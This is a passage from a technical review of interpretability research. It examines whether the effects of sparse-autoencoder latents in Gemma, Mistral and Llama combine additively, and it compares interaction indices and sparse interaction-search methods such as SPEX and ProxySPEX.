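$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{1}{V}\left[\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i<j} \bar I_{ij}^{\,2} + \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i<j<k} \bar I_{ijk}^{\,2} + \dots\right].$$

Here $\bar I_{ij}$ is a pair's contrast averaged over every background (every subset of the other latents). The three-way term $\bar I_{ijk}$ is the average change in a pair's contrast when a third latent is switched on. SAR₂ is the same expression without the first sum.

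All these terms are zero in the linear check described earlier, which replaces the rest of the model with a weighted sum. In 11 such checks, the largest median residual was about 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error.

### A small residual doesn't mean that single ablations add

In an invented example, a readout gains 0.25 for each latent kept and another 0.1 for each pair kept. With 16 latents, keeping one raises the readout by an average of 1 across all combinations of the other 15. The main effects have a variance of 4 and the 120 pairs add 0.075, so SAR₁ is 0.075/4.075, or 1.8%.

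The readout is 4 + 12 = 16 when all 16 latents are kept and zero when none are. Ablating one latent from the intact activation lowers the readout by 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. Summing this drop over all 16 latents predicts a total drop of 28, but ablating them all together lowers the readout by 16. Adding one latent to the empty coalition raises the readout by only 0.25, which predicts a total of 4 for all 16.

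A residual of 2% means that some set of coefficients, fitted to hundreds of joint runs, predicts the readout well. It doesn't mean that effects measured one latent at a time will add up. Ma, Mei and Sala introduce their measure by asking whether they do, but answering that would require comparing the fitted coefficients with single ablations on the same prompts.

### Residuals in three models

The main experiments cover six behaviors in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each at one late layer. The behaviors are copying a name, subject-verb agreement, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, the "Mary and John" task described earlier and comparing two numbers. With 1,000 prompts for each of the 18 combinations of model and behavior, the median SAR₁ ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. A sum of separate effects therefore explained about 92–98% of the variance for the typical prompt.

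The 57 settings with positive residuals, mentioned earlier, include these 18 along with other layers and four smaller models.

Factual recall had a larger residual than copying or agreement in all three models. Part of this gap may come from the readout, which is a single token's logit for factual recall but a difference between logits for copying and agreement. An edit that shifts all logits by the same amount changes the single logit but not the difference.

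### The rotation control

A low residual could mean that the later layers are nearly linear in this region, in which case any way of dividing up the activation would look additive. To test this, Ma, Mei and Sala replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same space and have the same sum. For three latents with contributions $A$, $B$ and $C$, one possible set of mixtures is

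$$\tfrac13(-A + 2B + 2C), \qquad \tfrac13(2A - B + 2C), \qquad \tfrac13(2A + 2B - C).$$

They then kept and removed mixtures in the same way as latents. The table gives the median SAR₁ in percent on 100 prompts per combination, first for the latents and then for the mixtures.

| Behavior | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 4.1, 8.3 | 2.3, 5.8 | 5.9, 16.6 |
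| Subject-verb agreement | 3.3, 7.6 | 2.18, 11.96 | 1.9, 7.0 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 3.9, 8.1 | 2.4, 14.1 | 10.9, 14.9 |
| Recalling a fact | 5.6, 9.4 | 5.5, 13.3 | 8.0, 13.8 |
| "Mary and John" | 2.1, 2.4 | 1.6, 3.8 | 4.9, 7.9 |
| Comparing numbers | 2.2, 3.2 | 6.5, 6.6 | 6.3, 17.8 |

The latents were more additive than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons, often by a factor of two or more. The gap nearly disappeared for number comparison in Mistral, where the latents were more additive than the median mixture on only 54% of prompts.

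With a fair coin, the edited activations have the same average and covariance whether one removes latents or mixtures, so the difference can't come from larger edits. The difference is good evidence that the SAE's directions suit the model's later computation better than arbitrary directions in the same space.

Another possible explanation is that removing mixtures produces less natural activations than removing latents, and later layers may respond to them less linearly. Removing the first mixture above leaves $\tfrac43 A + \tfrac13 B + \tfrac13 C$, so the first latent is now stronger than in the original activation. With 16 latents and a random rotation, roughly a third of the latents in a typical run end up above their original strength or below zero, although SAE latents are never negative. A control that kept every latent between zero and its original strength would settle whether this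 explanation is right.

### What pairwise terms add

Someone choosing which latents to edit may only need to know which coalitions have the largest effects. Ma, Mei and Sala therefore report rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of held-out coalitions. Averaged over the 18 combinations, rank fidelity was 0.9782 for the first-order model and 0.9959 for the pairwise model, and the pairwise model scored higher in every combination. Choosing the coalition that the model ranked first, instead of the best one, lost 2.7% of the readout's range with the first-order model and 0.5% with the pairwise model.

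The pairwise model has 120 more coefficients than the first-order model, which could help for reasons unrelated to pairs. Control models with 120 random three-way terms in place of the pair terms ranked coalitions worse than the pairwise model in all 18 combinations. The pair terms therefore do improve the ranking, although the first-order ranking was already nearly correct.

Steering gave very different results. They took 16 latents, each from a different layer, that earlier work had selected for improving Llama 3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. Here, a coalition is the set of directions added to the model. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions for each of 1,024 coalitions, using half the coalitions for fitting. SAR₁ was 0.64, and the pairwise model lowered the residual to 0.39 and raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

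The choice of readout may explain much of the difference between 0.64 and the residuals of a few percent in the other experiments. Accuracy can be non-additive even if the effects on the logits add. Recording the logit margin between the correct answer and the highest-scoring alternative in the same runs would show whether the non-additivity is already present in the logits or comes from using accuracy as the readout. The number of latents also matters, since SAR₁ for steering was 0.26 with 6 latents and 0.79 with 20.

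The improvement was uneven across subjects. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell in economics, engineering, law and mathematics. In law, the held-out residual grew from 0.77 to 0.93, which can happen when pairs explain little and the extra coefficients mostly fit noise. According to the abstract, pairwise models also chose better combinations on five benchmarks, but this experiment doesn't appear in the body of the paper.

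### Depth and reconstruction

Residuals usually shrink toward the end of the network. SAR₁ fell between the earliest and latest sampled layers in eight of nine comparisons. For name copying in Mistral, it fell from 17.7% at layer 8 to 2.0% at layer 24. The random mixtures showed the same decline in eight of nine comparisons, so residuals shrink partly because fewer nonlinear layers remain after the edit.

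Llama's residual for name copying was 20% at layer 8, 4.5% at layer 21 and 26% at layer 27, so it doesn't rise or fall steadily with depth. The main comparison uses layer 21 for Llama. On all four behaviors measured at several depths, that layer had lower residuals than both the earliest and the latest sampled layer. The main results for Llama therefore describe an unusually additive part of the model.

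Ma, Mei and Sala also compared six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma 3 1B. They measured how often the first-order model got the direction of a coalition's effect wrong. Across prompts, this error rate correlated at 0.27 to 0.43 with SAR₁, but at only −0.11 to −0.01 with the fraction of variance unexplained in the reconstruction. Some of the first correlation is automatic, because both measures are computed from the first-order model's errors on the same coalitions. The more informative result is that how well an SAE reconstructed an activation did not predict how nearly additive its latents' effects were.

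### Interactions that coalitions cannot detect

Like any experiment that edits the activation vector directly, this one can't detect nonlinear storage. A positive residual is evidence only about the later layers and the readout.

It also can't detect interactions with features that the dictionary missed, because those features remain in the reconstruction error, which is the same in every run. If the dictionary has merged two features into one latent, their interaction is counted as part of that latent's separate effect. The 16 latents are the most active ones, so they may not include a weakly active latent that matters for the behavior.

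The experiments also don't test whether the edited activations resemble anything the model normally produces. They remove each of the 16 latents with probability 1/2, so 92% of coalitions are missing between 5 and 11 of them. The removals all happen at a single token position, while the other positions keep their original activations. Only 0.2% of coalitions are missing at most two latents, so a sample of 384 contains fewer than one of these on average. The residual therefore mostly reflects activations that are missing about half of their strongest latents.

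Subtracting only half of each contribution made the results more additive, lowering SAR₁ in eight of nine settings. This is expected for a smooth readout, because its contrasts shrink faster than its main effects as the edits get smaller.

### How interaction indices weight the backgrounds

SAR gives one number for all interactions. To score a particular pair, one can average its contrast over backgrounds, as the Shapley–Taylor index does in *Interactions between crosscoder features*. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) traces the idea to Owen, a game theorist who averaged the contrast between two players over coalitions of the others. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are both averages of this kind and differ only in their weights.

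With 16 latents, each pair has 16,384 possible backgrounds, which are the subsets of the other 14 latents. The Banzhaf index weights every background equally, so its average is dominated by backgrounds containing about half of the other latents, since most do. The Shapley index gives every background size the same total weight, and the Shapley–Taylor index favors small backgrounds. The Möbius coefficient uses only the empty background, whereas ablating two latents from the intact activation uses only the background containing all 14 others.

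The last column of the table shows each method's result for an extreme case of redundancy, where the readout is 1 if at least one of the 16 latents remains and 0 if none does. The contrast for any pair is −1 in the empty background and 0 in every other background.

| Method | Weight on the empty background | Weight on backgrounds with 7 others | Weight on the full background | Score with 16 redundant latents |
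|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 100% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, pairs | 12.5% | 6.7% | 0.8% | −0.125 |
| Shapley | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | −0.067 |
| Banzhaf | 0.006% | 20.9% | 0.006% | −0.00006 |
| Two ablations from the intact activation | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

All five scores are correct answers to different questions, so a score for a pair means little unless the researcher states the weighting.

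Choosing each coalition's features by fair coin flips weights all coalitions equally, as the Banzhaf index does. Marichal and Mathonet recall a proof that the Banzhaf index of a pair is its coefficient in the best pairwise fit under this weighting. SAR therefore has the same weakness as the Banzhaf index. In the redundant example, the exact SAR₁ is 0.9998, but a sample of 384 coalitions has a 0.6% chance of including the empty one. If the sample misses it, the readout is constant across the sample and the estimated residual is zero.

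One remedy is to change the probability $p$ of keeping a latent. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote among three players. The contrast between two players is 1 if the third is absent, because both are needed, and −1 if the third is present, because either is enough. The weighted average is $1 - 2p$, which is 0.8 for $p = 0.1$, zero for $p = 0.5$ and −0.8 for $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.5$, adding pairwise terms does not improve the fit, and SAR₁ and SAR₂ are both 0.25, even though every pair interacts in every background.

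Averaging the weighted index over all values of $p$ gives the Shapley index. Researchers could also sample coalitions using the weights that make a first-order fit give Shapley values, which would include many more nearly empty and nearly full coalitions. Ma, Mei and Sala point out that whether one latent is kept would then depend on whether others are kept, so the residual wouldn't split into separate shares for pairs, triples and so on.

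### Searching among hundreds of inputs

A pairwise model of 200 latents has 20,101 coefficients, so fitting it by ordinary least squares would take more than 20,000 runs per prompt. Larger searches have to assume that only a few interactions are strong. Some evidence supports this assumption when the units are parts of the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3–5% of all interactions nearly reproduce a model's output for every combination of masked inputs. In samples of 20 prompts per model and dataset, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also finds that a small set of strong interactions dominates predictions.

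Whether interactions are sparse depends on how you count them. The redundant readout above is a single OR of 16 latents, but writing it as a sum of products takes 65,535 terms of equal size. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* counts both AND and OR interactions, which makes it easier to find a short list of interactions.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses sparsity to search for interactions among about 1,000 inputs. It represents the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of inputs. Each term is a Fourier coefficient multiplied by a sign that flips whenever an input in the subset is masked or unmasked.

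1. Choose masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred groups, and measure only the total of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one of them.
2. Repeat the measurements with certain inputs switched in every mask. A group's total changes sign if an odd number of the switched inputs belong to its large coefficient.
3. Read the members of the subset from the pattern of signs.

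In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, the total for the pair "never" and "fails" changes sign when either word is switched, but not when "acting" is. Switching inputs one at a time would take as many repetitions as there are inputs. Kang and colleagues instead switch groups of inputs chosen by an error-correcting code, so the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Their method, SPEX, reconstructed model outputs up to about 20% better than methods that score inputs separately, but they warn that it can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

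With 100 inputs, SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by training boosted decision trees to predict the model's output on masked inputs, then extracting the interactions from the trees. This works because strong interactions tend to be hierarchical. In two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one input from a strong interaction were also among the strongest.

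Some of that hierarchy comes from the Fourier description. Let $u$ and $v$ be −1 for an input that is kept and 1 for one that is masked. The AND of two inputs is $\tfrac14(1 - u - v + uv)$, so the pair and both single inputs have coefficients of equal size. Any conjunction therefore looks hierarchical in this form. An XOR has no single-input terms. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their method does worse on interactions without a hierarchy, so it may miss pairs whose members have no effect on their own.

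They also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, setting heads to zero and measuring accuracy on history questions. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in later layers than in earlier ones. The fitted models were more useful than first-order models for deciding which heads to remove. As with steering, some of these interactions may have come from using accuracy as the readout.

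These methods need only inputs that can be switched on and off and a numerical output to measure, so researchers could also apply them to SAE latents. However, the fitted trees may be wrong, and errors matter most for small interactions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) calculates the indices exactly for the trees, then uses the original runs to estimate what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, this method had lower error than ProxySPEX. But the correction gets noisier as interactions involve more inputs. For interactions among up to $k$ of $n$ inputs, the paper recommends the correction only when $n$ is below 30 or the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. With 200 latents, the number of runs would need to be much larger than 200 for pairs and 40,000 for triples.
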